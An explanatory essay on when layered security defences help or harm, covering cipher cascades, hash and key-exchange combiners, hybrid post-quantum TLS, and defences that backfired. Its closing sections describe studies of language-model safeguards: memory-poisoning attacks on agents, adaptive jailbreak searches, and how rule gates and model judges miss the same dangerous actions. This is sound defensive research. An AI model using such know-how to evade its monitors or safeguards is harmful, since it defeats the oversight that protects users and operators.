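Suppose the attacker knows that the message is always A or B. The first cipher is useless, because it always turns A into C and B into D. The second is perfectly secure by itself, because A and B are each equally likely to become C or D. But it always turns C into A and D into B, so the cascade outputs the original message. Adding the first cipher has destroyed the protection that the second one gave, even though the keys are independent.

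If the two ciphers swap places, the message is secure again. This fits Maurer and Massey's theorem that a cascade is at least as hard to break as its first cipher. The theorem holds even if the attacker knows what the message probably contains and can know or choose whole blocks. Their proof gives this attacker every key except the first. The extra keys can only help the attacker, who can use them to undo all the later ciphers but must still break the first. Because the keys are independent, the extra ones reveal nothing about the first key.

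So the theorem gives a weaker guarantee than Even and Goldreich's, but against a stronger attacker. A company that trusts its present cipher and wants to add an unfamiliar one should encrypt with the trusted cipher first, then encrypt the result with the new cipher under a separate key. Against the attacks in the model, adding the new cipher second cannot weaken the encryption, but adding it first might.

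Ciphers that XOR the message with a keystream give the same result in any order, so any of them can count as the first, and the cascade is at least as strong as its strongest cipher. Maurer and Massey therefore recommended combining a few keystream generators built on different principles instead of putting all available resources into one large generator. They warned that each generator still needs a key long enough to prevent an attacker from trying every possible key.

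### Why two keys may add only one bit

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American cipher from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key. Trying every key takes 2⁵⁶ attempts, or about 72 quadrillion. If a message is encrypted twice with independent keys, an attacker needs only about 2⁵⁷ operations, even though there are 2¹¹² possible pairs of keys.

The *meet-in-the-middle attack* does this by working from both ends. Pommerening, in *Bitblock Ciphers*, traces its name to Merkle and Hellman in 1981. The attacker needs a message block and its doubly encrypted version, and proceeds as follows:

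1. Encrypt the message block with each of the 2⁵⁶ possible first keys, and store the results in a table.
2. Decrypt the final block with each of the 2⁵⁶ possible second keys, and look up each result in the table.
3. When a result is in the table, the two keys that produced it are a candidate pair.
4. Test the candidates on another known block to eliminate false matches.

DES blocks have 64 bits, so about 2⁴⁸ wrong key pairs match on the first block by chance. A second known block usually eliminates all of them.

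*Meet in the middle attack*, a tutorial on double DES, calculates that the table needs 2⁵⁶ entries. At 15 bytes each, enough for a block and its key, the table takes up about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Storing that much data is a serious obstacle, but a different one from performing 2¹¹² operations, and storage gets cheaper over time.

Breaking double encryption is like opening a safe inside another safe, each with a three-digit code. A thief needs at most 2,000 attempts, not a million, because the outer door opens when its code is right. With double encryption, nothing shows that one key is correct while the other is still wrong, but the table lets the attacker search for each key separately, so the work still adds up instead of multiplying.

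A third independent key does help. The attacker can store the results for one key but must then try all 2¹¹² combinations of the other two. Triple DES therefore offers at most about the strength people might have expected from two keys.

### Two fingerprints for one message

Hash functions show a similar gap. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. If an attacker finds a *collision*, two messages with the same hash, someone who digitally signs one may in effect have signed the other. For a good 160-bit hash, finding a collision takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts, because every new message can match any of the earlier ones.

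Joux (2004) showed in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* that finding a collision for two different concatenated 160-bit hashes can take only about 2⁸⁰ attempts. Cryptographers had expected it to take roughly 2¹⁶⁰, as it would for a good 320-bit hash.

His attack uses the fact that most hash functions are *iterated*, meaning they process a message one block at a time and update a running value with each block. Call the two hashes F and G, and suppose F is iterated. The attacker first finds two different blocks that change F's starting value to the same new value, which takes about 2⁸⁰ work. From that value, the attacker finds another two blocks that lead to the same next value. Choosing either block at each step gives four messages that all have the same hash under F.

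After 80 such steps, the attacker has 2⁸⁰ messages with the same F hash. The attacker can expect two of them to have the same G hash as well, which makes those two a collision for both functions. The 80 searches take about 2⁸⁶ operations, and computing G adds at most about the same number. Finding a message that produces a given pair of hashes takes roughly 2¹⁶¹ operations instead of the expected 2³²⁰.

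The attack doesn't require the two hashes to share a weakness. Joux showed that it works even if G is an idealised random function, which is independent of every other function. Adding more hashes doesn't restore the expected strength either. With three iterated 160-bit hashes, his formula gives about 2⁹⁵ operations to find a collision, compared with about 2²⁴⁰ for an ideal hash of their combined length.

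Joux also looked for published schemes that his attack would break, and was surprised to find that something blocked it in every case he examined. His result still refuted the common belief that a designer can add up the lengths of two hashes to find their combined strength.

### Combinations that survive if one part does

A *robust combiner* takes several schemes for the same job and produces a scheme that is secure as long as at least one of them is. This guarantee depends only on the strongest scheme, so it does not imply that the schemes' strengths multiply.

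Concatenating the outputs of two hash functions is a robust combiner for collision resistance, because two messages that collide under the combined hash must collide under both functions. Joux's attack doesn't contradict this, because it still requires finding collisions in F, one of the two functions.

Whether a combiner is robust depends on what it is supposed to protect, so the same construction can fail when used for another purpose. Suppose a website stores two hashes of each password, one deliberately slow to compute and one fast. An attacker who steals both can test guesses against the fast hash and use the slow one only to confirm a match. Joux describes the more general case, where messages come from a small enough set that a shortcut against one of the hashes gives the attacker a candidate message. The pair is then no stronger than the weaker hash.

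### Why XOR is not enough for exchanged keys

Two computers often use a *key encapsulation mechanism*, or KEM, to agree on a secret key. The recipient publishes a public key. The sender uses it to generate a fresh secret key k together with a message c. The recipient can then recover k from c with the matching private key. An eavesdropper who sees c should learn nothing about k.

The sender could use two KEMs to guard against a flaw in one. Messages c₁ and c₂ carry the keys k₁ and k₂, and both sides use k₁ XOR k₂ as their session key. This is a robust combiner against an eavesdropper. If k₁ is random and unknown to the attacker, so is the session key, even if the attacker knows k₂.

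It fails against an attacker who can also alter messages. The standard test for such attackers lets them submit any message except the target itself and learn the key that the recipient derives. In practice, a recipient might reveal such keys through a faulty program or by the way it responds. The attacker, who wants the session key for the pair (c₁, c₂), can do the following:

1. Use the recipient's public key for the second KEM to create a new message d₂, whose key m₂ the attacker therefore knows.
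2. Submit (c₁, d₂), learn k₁ XOR m₂, and XOR that with m₂ to get k₁.
3. Create a message d₁ for the first KEM, submit (d₁, c₂), and get k₂ in the same way.
4. XOR k₁ with k₂ to get the original session key.

The combination is weaker than either KEM alone, even if both are flawless. Each KEM is secure by itself because the attacker may not ask for the key that belongs to the target message. In the combination, (c₁, d₂) counts as a new message, so the attacker may ask for its key, and the answer reveals k₁.

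Hashing k₁ and k₂ together avoids this attack but isn't always enough. If one KEM is flawed, the attacker may be able to change c₂ into a different message that still yields k₂. The altered pair then gives the same session key, which the attacker is allowed to request.

Giacon, Heuer and Poettering (2018), in *KEM Combiners*, repaired the problem by making the session key depend on the messages as well as on the keys inside them. One of their constructions can use HMAC, the keyed function that also protects macaroons:

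session key = HMAC(k₁, c₁ and c₂) XOR HMAC(k₂, c₁ and c₂)

If the attacker replaces c₂ with d₂, both HMAC values change, so the recipient's answer doesn't help the attacker work out the original session key unless the attacker knows both k₁ and k₂. Giacon and colleagues proved that combiners of this kind resist message-altering attackers if at least one of the KEMs does. They also proved this for a simpler design that hashes both keys and both messages together, but that proof treats the hash as an ideal random function.

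### Hybrid key exchange and quantum computers

Robust combiners have become important because of quantum computers. A large enough one could break the elliptic-curve methods that browsers and websites have long used to agree on keys. Nobody has built one yet, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. In August 2024 NIST, the American standards institute, published a replacement called ML-KEM. It relies on mathematical problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers.

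A *hybrid* key exchange uses both kinds of method. For example, X25519MLKEM768 combines ML-KEM with the elliptic-curve method X25519. It works in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web pages. TLS joins the two secret keys and derives the session keys from them and a hash of the messages exchanged, so changing a message changes the derived keys, as in Giacon and colleagues' constructions. An attacker who has recorded a session has to break both methods to read it.

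Hybrids are already widely used. By late October 2025, most traffic from human users on the network of Cloudflare, a large internet company, used post-quantum encryption, according to its *2025年のポスト量子インターネットの現状* (2025).

The dispute in 2026 was about whether to standardise ML-KEM without the older method beside it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, has put the hybrid on its standards track. A draft announcement for *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3*, from the IETF's steering group (IESG), describes the hybrid as approved as a Proposed Standard. In *Last Call* (2026), the IESG then asked for final comments by 13 August on the version with ML-KEM alone. That document would be only "Informational", a status for specifications outside the standards track.

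*Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how contentious this was. An earlier attempt ended without consensus in December 2025. In July 2026 the TLS working group's chairs declared rough consensus, estimating that about seven in ten of the established participants and experts supported publication. The cryptographers Nadim Kobeissi, Tanja Lange and Daniel J. Bernstein remained opposed. The IETF's registry of TLS options will mark the hybrid as recommended, while its mark for ML-KEM alone means that the IETF has made no statement on its suitability.

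Supporters of hybrids argue that someone might later find a way to recover ML-KEM's keys from recorded traffic, though they don't claim that anyone can break it today. Every session that relied on ML-KEM alone would then become readable, including old ones. In a hybrid, X25519 would still protect sessions from anyone without a large quantum computer. It would also help if a programming mistake leaked ML-KEM's keys, which is a realistic worry with new software.

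The extra overhead seems small. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a mailing-list message opposing the ML-KEM-only option, Lee (2026) estimates it at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time. ML-KEM-768's public key alone is 1,184 bytes, so 32 more make little difference to most connections.

A stronger objection to hybrids is their complexity. Developers must write, test and certify two sets of code, and a serious bug in either, such as one that lets an attacker take over the whole program, exposes the data however well the other algorithm works. The proof that a robust combiner stays secure when one algorithm is broken does not cover an attacker who controls the computer. The older algorithm also adds no protection against anyone who has a large quantum computer, and organisations that then want to remove it will face another migration.

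Some organisations need a specification for ML-KEM alone. Ivezic reports that the mobile and wireless standards bodies O-RAN and IEEE 802.11 supported publication, and that some procurement rules prescribe ML-KEM by itself. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, replied to Lee that publication would only give those who choose to use ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to do so. According to Ivezic, Lange worried that readers would take publication as an endorsement anyway. The IETF's standard for OpenPGP, which encrypts email and files, avoids this by allowing lattice methods only in hybrids.

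The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a mixed position on hybrids. According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, the agency urged organisations to upgrade to TLS 1.3 and pointed to the hybrid methods available in it. But its rules for national security systems require ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version of ML-KEM, so the popular hybrid with ML-KEM-768 doesn't meet them.

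In the same week as the agency's advice, the AI company Anthropic disclosed mathematical results that raised theoretical questions about the kind of lattices behind ML-KEM. iTnews reports that an independent panel of cryptographers concluded the attack was far from breaking the current standards, and advised organisations to keep migrating and to use the highest available security levels. The episode somewhat strengthens the case for hybrids, because research on these lattices is still producing new results, but it doesn't justify going back to X25519 alone, which has a known weakness against quantum computers.

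The hybrid looks like the better choice for most connections whose contents must stay secret for years, and Ivezic recommends it as the default. But the two methods usually share a random number generator. If an attacker can predict the generator's output, both secret keys are exposed, and the proof no longer applies because it assumes the keys are independent.

ML-KEM could make such a flaw easier to exploit. During the IETF's review, Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that ML-KEM reveals some of the generator's raw output to the other party in the exchange. This is harmless if the generator is sound, but if it has been sabotaged, a malicious client might use that output to predict the server's later random numbers, including its X25519 keys for other people's sessions. The working group added a warning to the specification.

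## When has an added defence made a system weaker?

The danger that ML-KEM could expose a sabotaged random number generator is still hypothetical, but other added defences have weakened real systems. Each failed to meet at least one of the conditions under which a new layer can only help.

### Browser filters that rewrote safe pages

In *cross-site scripting* (XSS), an attacker gets a website to deliver the attacker's script to a visitor. Suppose a shop's search page displays the search term from a link. If the shop doesn't make the term harmless first, an attacker can put a script in a link, and the browser of anyone who follows it will run the script as if the shop had written it.

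Microsoft released Internet Explorer 8 in 2009 with a filter to stop malicious links from injecting scripts into web pages. The filter compared each link with the page that came back. If the same suspicious text appeared in both, it changed a character of that text in the page so that the script wouldn't run. But a match doesn't prove that the text came from the link. An attacker could copy a piece of the page's own code into a link, and the filter would then damage that code in the page.

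This let outsiders choose which of a page's scripts to disable. Changing one character can also alter how a browser reads everything after it. In 2010 the security researchers Eduardo Vela Nava and David Lindsay showed that on some pages the filter's change turned harmless text, such as a visitor's comment, into a working script. The websites had handled the text correctly, so these pages were vulnerable only because of the filter. Microsoft issued fixes, and websites could tell the browser to switch the filter off, as Google did for its own sites.

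A filter can instead refuse to show the page. A similar filter in Google's Chrome, the XSS Auditor, could do this, but blocking leaked information about the page. Another website could put a guess about the page's contents in a link, send the browser there, and learn whether the guess was right by observing whether the Auditor reacted. Google removed the Auditor in 2019, citing these leaks, the many ways around the filter, and the legitimate pages it broke. Content Security Policy doesn't require the browser to guess what is an attack, because the site states its restrictions in advance and nothing in an attacker's link can change them.

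### Inspecting encrypted traffic

HTTPS uses TLS encryption to stop outsiders from reading or altering a web connection. The browser checks the website's certificate to confirm it has reached the right site. But encryption also hides malware from security products, so many of them intercept the connection. The product poses as the website, reads the decrypted traffic, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The product or a company's administrator installs a certificate on the computer so that the browser accepts the impersonation without a warning.

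The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, says in its alert *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* that when a security product intercepts HTTPS traffic, the browser can verify only its connection to that product. The security of the rest of the route depends on the product's checks. The product therefore replaces the browser's protection, though the buyer may think of it as an extra layer.

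Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, measured how often HTTPS connections are intercepted and how interception affects their security. They examined nearly eight billion connection attempts to three large internet services over one week. A browser starts each connection by listing the encryption methods it supports, and this list differs between types of browser. If a connection claimed to come from Firefox but carried a list that Firefox never sends, something had intercepted it. The researchers then graded the lists and compared them with what the browser would have offered without interception. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

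| Connections to | Intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure | All connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% | 3.9% |
| Popular online shops | 6.2% | 32% | 2.0% |
| Sites on Cloudflare's network (US) | 10.9% | 54% | 5.9% |

Interception modestly improved security for some people with old browsers, which may partly explain the lower figure for shops. But between 10% and 40% of the intercepted connections offered encryption methods so weak that an attacker on the network could later break into and decrypt them. Among connections intercepted by devices on company networks, 58% had severe weaknesses of this kind.

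Durumeric and colleagues also tested 32 products in early 2016. Three left security unchanged and 29 reduced it. Fifteen of those 29 had severe flaws, such as failing to check websites' certificates properly. Some manufacturers had made mistakes when writing or modifying TLS code, while others shipped code libraries that were years out of date.

The installed certificate could also disable *pinning*, which at the time let a website tell browsers to accept only particular keys. Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped this check when the certificate they received traced back to one that someone had installed on the computer, so pinning gave no protection against a badly made interception product.

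These figures are a decade old, and products may have improved since. They measure how weak the connections were, but not how many attackers took advantage or how much malware the inspection stopped. Still, a malware scanner does nothing against someone who eavesdrops on the network, so users lost protection against that attacker. Several of the antivirus products that the researchers examined, including Windows Defender and Norton Security, looked for malware without intercepting HTTPS.

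Virus Bulletin's *Security products and HTTPS* (2017) accepts interception by an organisation that does it well, as long as users can reach websites directly in some other way, such as on their own phones. It rules out interception by governments, presumably because citizens would find it much harder to avoid. By the set argument, doing it well means that the product's connection stops every attack that the browser's own connection would have stopped. That is demanding because browsers receive updates every few weeks and the product has to keep up with all of them.

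### Kernel defences that revealed what another was hiding

The Linux kernel stores sensitive data at random locations in memory, so an attacker who finds a bug that can overwrite memory still needs to know where to write. In *When Good Kernel Defenses Go Bad*, Maar, Giner and colleagues (2025) checked 127 kernel defences and found three that reveal these locations.

The leak comes from how a processor translates memory addresses. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones. To save time, it keeps recent translations in a small store, the *translation lookaside buffer* (TLB), where each entry covers one block of memory. The kernel mostly uses 2-megabyte blocks, but certain defences make it use 4-kilobyte ones.

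An unprivileged program can infer which entries the processor has been using by measuring small delays. This locates an object only to within 2 megabytes when the blocks are large. Small blocks make the result 512 times as precise, and the attacker can work out the rest by controlling what the kernel stores nearby.

Of the 127 defences, 114 applied to the kernel versions the researchers tested. Twelve of those changed how the kernel arranges its memory, and three of the twelve moved objects into small blocks. One of the three enforces strict memory permissions. The other two give separate virtual addresses to the kernel's heap and stack, which hold its working data.

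On recent Intel processors, locating an object took 0.3 to 17.8 seconds on an idle machine, with almost no errors. Under heavy load, the error rate rose to about 7%. The attacker must already be able to run programs on the computer and must have found a memory bug, so the three defences don't make an attack possible by themselves. They make exploiting an existing bug much more reliable, and they bring back some types of attack that other defences had largely prevented.

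Maar and colleagues argue that the stack defence makes the system less secure overall. They don't claim this about the other two, which may still improve security on balance. Ordinary tests of each layer wouldn't reveal the problem, because the kernel still places its data at random and the stack defence still works as designed. The conflict is also hard to remove. The researchers discuss stopping the kernel from using small blocks for its objects, but the three defences depend on those blocks.

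Three out of 127 is a small share, so the study gives no reason to think that most kernel defences do harm. However, the researchers looked for only one kind of leak and may have missed other kinds of interference.

### Security products as a way in

Security products often run with high privileges and read data sent by strangers, so a flaw in one can be more useful to an attacker than a flaw in the programs it protects.

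Ivanti makes Connect Secure, a gateway that employees use to reach their company's network from outside. In January 2024 it disclosed two flaws in the gateway that attackers were already using. Together they let an outsider run commands on it without logging in. The US government told its civilian agencies to apply a temporary fix, then ordered them at the end of the month to disconnect the devices.

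Removing the gateway would expose a company's internal servers directly to the internet, so cases like this don't prove that companies would be safer without one. The damage depends on whether those servers check every user or admit anyone who comes through the gateway.

A security product can also do harm when there is no attacker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its intrusion-detection software, part of which runs inside the Windows kernel. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost access to systems. Because a crashed computer lets no attack through, a designer who judged Falcon only by its miss rate would not have counted this loss of availability as a failure.

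### Machine-learning defences that undo one another

The owner of a machine-learning model may want to defend it against people who try to fool it, steal it or extract private information from it. These defences are hard to keep independent because many of them change the same training data or the same *parameters*, the numbers the model learns in training.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed defences that reduce one risk but affect others. In *adversarial training*, for example, developers train a model on inputs with small changes designed to fool it. The model becomes harder to fool, but its behaviour on its training examples differs more from its behaviour on new ones. An outsider can then more easily tell whether the training data included a particular person's record, which is serious if the records came from a hospital.

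Duddu and colleagues conjecture that such side effects arise from *overfitting*, when a model does much better on its training data than on new data, and from *memorisation* of individual records. Adversarial training and easier identification of training records both go along with a larger gap between performance on training data and on new data, so strengthening adversarial training tends to make training records easier to identify. The researchers used this kind of reasoning to predict two side effects that nobody had studied, and their experiments supported both.

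A defence can also have helpful side effects. *Differential privacy* adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. This protects the privacy of the people in the data and also makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt the model by planting bad examples.

Some defences undermine each other more directly. According to *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024), a later defence may override the changes an earlier one made, or remove a weakness the earlier one relied on.

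Watermarking is a defence that lets a model's owner prove ownership later. The owner might add a small white square to some training images and give all of them the same label, so that the model learns to give that label whenever an image contains the square. Attackers use the same technique, called a *backdoor*, to make models misbehave. A later defence that removes backdoors will therefore remove the watermark too. In one test on images of clothing, a model responded correctly to its watermark 99.9% of the time. Further training to remove backdoors reduced that to 10%, about the same as for a model that had never had a watermark.

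The researchers turned these two causes into a procedure called Def\Con, which predicts whether a pair of defences will conflict without running an experiment. It divides defences into those that act before, during and after training, and works as follows:

1. If both defences act at the same stage, go to step 2. Otherwise go to step 3.
2. If the later defence changes the whole model or all of the training data, predict a conflict. If it changes only a few records or outputs, or nothing, predict no conflict.
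3. If the earlier defence doesn't use a weakness, predict no conflict. If it does, go to step 4.
4. If the later defence protects against that weakness, predict a conflict. Otherwise predict none.

Def\Con gave the right answer for seven of eight pairs of defences that other researchers had already tested. It wrongly predicted that differential privacy would remove a watermark in the training data. The watermark, which used subtler changes than a backdoor does, survived. The eight pairs are a weak test because Duddu and colleagues had used earlier research to refine the procedure.

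They then tested 30 new pairs on the clothing images and on photographs of faces, and Def\Con was right about 27. Predicting "no conflict" every time would have been right about 22, because only eight of the 30 pairs conflicted. Def\Con predicted five of those eight conflicts. An older rule, which treats defences as compatible if they act at different stages, predicted none.

*Balanced accuracy* averages the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, to correct for their uneven numbers. Def\Con scored 81%, and the older rule scored 36%. Adjusting the defences' settings removed one of the conflicts Def\Con had missed, which raised its score to 86%.

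Missed conflicts matter most to a designer, because a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary experiment. One pair that Def\Con wrongly classed as compatible was adversarial training followed by *pruning*, which deletes some parameters to remove backdoors. With adversarial training alone, the model classified 77% of the altered clothing images correctly, and pruning cut this to 46%. For the faces, it fell from 37% to zero. The researchers suspect that pruning deleted parameters that also made the model hard to fool. Def\Con has no step that checks for shared parameters, so it couldn't have predicted this.

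The experiments used only image classifiers and left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, all of which Def\Con predicts will conflict. The researchers also tested five combinations of three defences and found that they could work together, but they built these from pairs already known to be compatible. Def\Con is therefore useful for ruling out bad combinations with little effort, but a designer should still test the ones it predicts will work.

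### Four defences around one memory

Interference can also come from ordinary programming mistakes. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, studied AI agents that save notes from a conversation in a memory store and look them up later. An attacker who plants a false note can mislead the agent in a later conversation. Bhowmik combined four defences against this:

- a search for suspicious phrases;
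- a check that each message came from the user;
- a language model that looks for signs of an attack in each message before the agent saves anything from it;
- a *reranker*, in which a language model judges each note when the agent retrieves it and drops the ones that seem untrustworthy.

In the code, each defence was a wrapper around whatever lay beneath it. Each could work alone, with the memory store directly underneath. When Bhowmik stacked all four, the reranker had another defence underneath instead. The reranker's code assumed direct access to the store, so it failed on every question.

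Bhowmik fixed this before the runs reported in the paper. It was easy to notice because the program crashed, but Bhowmik warns that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result. An earlier version of the code could fail silently, because it accepted a message or note if a language model hadn't returned a verdict after several attempts. Nothing in the results would have shown that the defence had stopped working.

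The reported runs contained no attacks, so they don't show whether four defences stop more attacks than one does, or whether the defences interfere with each other when an attack sets off several of them. The first two defences never blocked anything. With all four in place, accuracy did not detectably fall, and the extra processing was about the sum of what the two language-model checks needed separately.

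The reranker dropped 2.2% of the notes it evaluated when it ran alone and 1.3% in the full stack, but the notes differed between the two setups. The third defence had blocked a few messages, and blocking even one message changes which notes the agent saves afterwards. Bhowmik therefore doesn't treat the gap as an interaction between the defences. Measuring interference requires holding each layer's input constant, which is difficult when one layer determines what the next one receives.

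### The case for fewer layers

One argument for fewer layers is that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of layers. With n layers there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 3 layers have 3 pairs and 10 layers have 45. The 127 kernel defences have 8,001 pairs, not counting problems that involve three or more defences at once. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism also supports having fewer layers.

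Adding a layer can also take money and attention away from other layers. Suppose a company can afford either one good layer that misses 1% of attacks or two cheaper ones that each miss 10%. Both options miss 1% of attacks if the cheaper layers fail independently, but the cheaper pair misses more if their failures are positively correlated. A highly skilled attacker makes the pair a worse choice, since the skill needed to defeat one layer may be enough to defeat both.

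A third argument concerns how much there is to gain. Suppose the existing protection misses a share p of attacks, and a new layer would miss a share q of those. The new layer then stops p(1−q) of all attacks. If it also creates openings that let through a further share c, it helps only if:

c < p(1−q)

If the existing protection misses 10% of attacks and the new layer stops half of those, the layer can let through up to 5 new attacks in 100 before it does net harm. If the existing protection misses only 0.1%, the limit is 5 in 10,000. The better a system already is, the less room there is for flaws in an added layer. This helps explain the results for HTTPS interception, because up-to-date browsers already protected connections well. An adaptive attacker reduces the margin further, because someone who knows about a new opening can use it every time.

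The main reply is that these arguments are reasons to make layers restrict-only, not to do without them. Internet Explorer's filter rewrote pages, interception products set up their own connections, the kernel defences rearranged memory, and Ivanti's gateway granted access to a network. A layer that can only refuse does none of these things. If each new layer also meets the other conditions, the set argument applies to any number of layers, so nobody has to examine thousands of pairs.

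The reply is largely right, but a layer that can only refuse can still weaken a system. Chrome's XSS Auditor leaked information by blocking pages, and the sendmail flaw arose because a user could take a privilege away. A restrict-only layer is also a program, so an attacker who takes it over gains its privileges. The reply is therefore strongest for layers that have few privileges and whose refusals outsiders can't observe or influence.

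A malware scanner can come close to this if it runs as a separate process, receives a copy of each file, has no access to the network or to other files, and returns only "accept" or "reject". An attacker who takes over the scanner can make it accept a malicious file, but without the scanner that file would have got through anyway. The attacker could also make it reject everything, so the company needs a way to keep working when that happens. There is a much better case for leaving out a layer that needs control over the whole computer or has to replace a protection that is already strong.

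## Do the safeguards around language models fail independently?

Developers also protect language models with layers of safeguards. A filter may check what the user types, a second model may check the answer, and a gate may inspect each action an AI agent is about to take.

Two studies from 2026 measured how often such layers miss the same attacks. Yang tested gates on agents' actions, and Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse. In both studies, layers that looked quite different often failed on the same cases. The clearest exception was a gate made of fixed text rules.

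### Fixed rules and model judges

An agent with access to a company's tools can delete a database in a single step. Yang compared two kinds of gate meant to stop such actions. One is a list of 174 text patterns that flags any action whose wording matches a known danger. The other is a *judge*, a language model that reads the action and allows or blocks it. Yang tested the pattern list and four judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, on 1,119 actions, 560 of which a gate should block.

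| Pair | Each misses | Product rule | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

One of these judges missed 59 dangerous actions. Of those 59, the other judge caught only 30, while the rules caught 52. A plausible explanation is that the rules match particular strings of text, so whatever misleads a judge about the meaning of an action won't necessarily affect the rules.

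These figures count an action as caught if the gate asked for a human to review it, which is reasonable only if someone does the review. The OpenAI judge asked for a review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and counting those requests as misses raises its miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8%. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this choice. The next table counts review requests as misses. It gives the number of multiplication-equivalent layers beside the floor, which is the value a stack would have if only its best layer caught anything.

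| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor | Dangerous actions let through, of 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 | 27–53 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 | 7–14 |
| Rules and four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2 |

The rules combined with any single judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. This advantage mostly disappears under the lenient count, where the four judges let through only 5 actions and the rules do better only when paired with the OpenAI judge. The figure of 2.77 is also very rough, since it depends on just two actions.

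Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang added a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, for two of the three collections of actions. Pairing it with each of the other four gave between 1.26 and 1.34 equivalent layers, about the same as pairing two judges from one company.

A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added to the stack. Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud computing, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when combined with any three judges, the expanded rule layer let through exactly the same actions as before, because the judges already caught everything relevant that the new rules caught.

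### How far the rules' advantage extends

Yang also built the rule layer, and the three collections of actions come from the same project. The developers tuned the rules on the first collection, then added rules to fill gaps that the second exposed. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two collections. In the third, which covers areas such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, they missed 52.9%, or 46 of 87. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the dangerous actions that the other layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

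The evidence for independence is weaker on those 87 actions too. Pairing the rules with a judge gave 1.75 to 2.05 equivalent layers, but the floor for these pairs was already 1.54 to 1.73 because the rules were so much worse than the judges. The uncertainty ranges also overlapped with those for pairs of judges.

Yang then tested the layers on 558 dangerous pieces of code that another team had collected. Every layer missed more than half of them, with the rules missing 431 and the judges between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with a judge than a second judge did, but they were far from independent.

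Failing to find a correlation doesn't prove that there isn't one, so Yang tried to test for independence directly. The test used the *odds ratio*, which is the odds that the rules miss an action when the judge misses it, divided by the odds that they miss it when the judge catches it. A ratio of 1 means no connection. Yang decided beforehand to accept independence if the plausible range for this ratio lay entirely between 0.5 and 2. No pair passed, and three of the four had too little data to pass even if the layers had been perfectly independent. The range for the rules and the OpenAI judge was 0.31 to 10.

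An easier test required only a correlation below 0.3. All four rule-and-judge pairs passed, but so did a pair of judges whose misses were clearly related. Yang had said in advance that such a result would disqualify the test. The study therefore found no connection between the rules' misses and the judges', but it didn't establish that they were independent.

In 50 of 112 batches, an older version of one judge answered instead of the one Yang had requested, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field in the log. The switch affected 79% of the dangerous actions in the third collection but 32% in the first. When Yang repeated the tests with the model versions held fixed, some individual results changed a great deal. For example, a different version of one judge missed 21 dangerous actions instead of 95. But the difference between the two kinds of pair remained, so a designer can put more trust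 in it than in any single miss rate. Designers should also record which model answers each request.

Nobody in this study was trying to get past the gates. An attacker who can read the rules can word an action so that no rule matches it, which leaves only the judge. The study's most encouraging result is therefore the least likely to hold against an adaptive attacker.

### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

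Alotaibi and Ahmed did use an adaptive attacker, an automated search that knew which safeguard it faced. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and tried to get it to comply with 100 harmful requests:

- a filter for improbable text;
- a filter for unusual patterns of characters and words;
- a *guard model*, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe;
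- two *probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, one at a middle stage of processing and one at an early stage;
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse;
- an *aggregator*, which runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the answers.

With an attacker who adapts, "do these two safeguards fail together?" can mean three things. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each one separately:

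- **Shared vulnerability of requests.** The attacker prepares a different prompt for each safeguard. Do the same harmful requests succeed against both?
- **Shared failure on a prompt.** Both safeguards receive the same prompt. Do both let it through?
- **Failure of the assembled stack.** The attacker faces all the safeguards at once. How often does the attack succeed?

The exact rule for two layers applies only to both layers failing on the same prompt, and none of the three results can be used in place of another.

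### What happens with no safeguard at all

The correlations for shared vulnerability looked high, ranging from 0.49 to 0.65 across the fifteen possible pairs of safeguards, leaving out the guard model. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the safeguards share a weakness.

But Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the model with no safeguards in place. The search involves chance, so they ran it three times and compared which requests succeeded in each run. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.62. No two safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above this average, and the three correlations between undefended runs differed from one another by much more than that. The data are therefore not evidence that any two of these safeguards share a special weakness. The correlations between safeguards may arise only because some requests are easier to get past the model than others.

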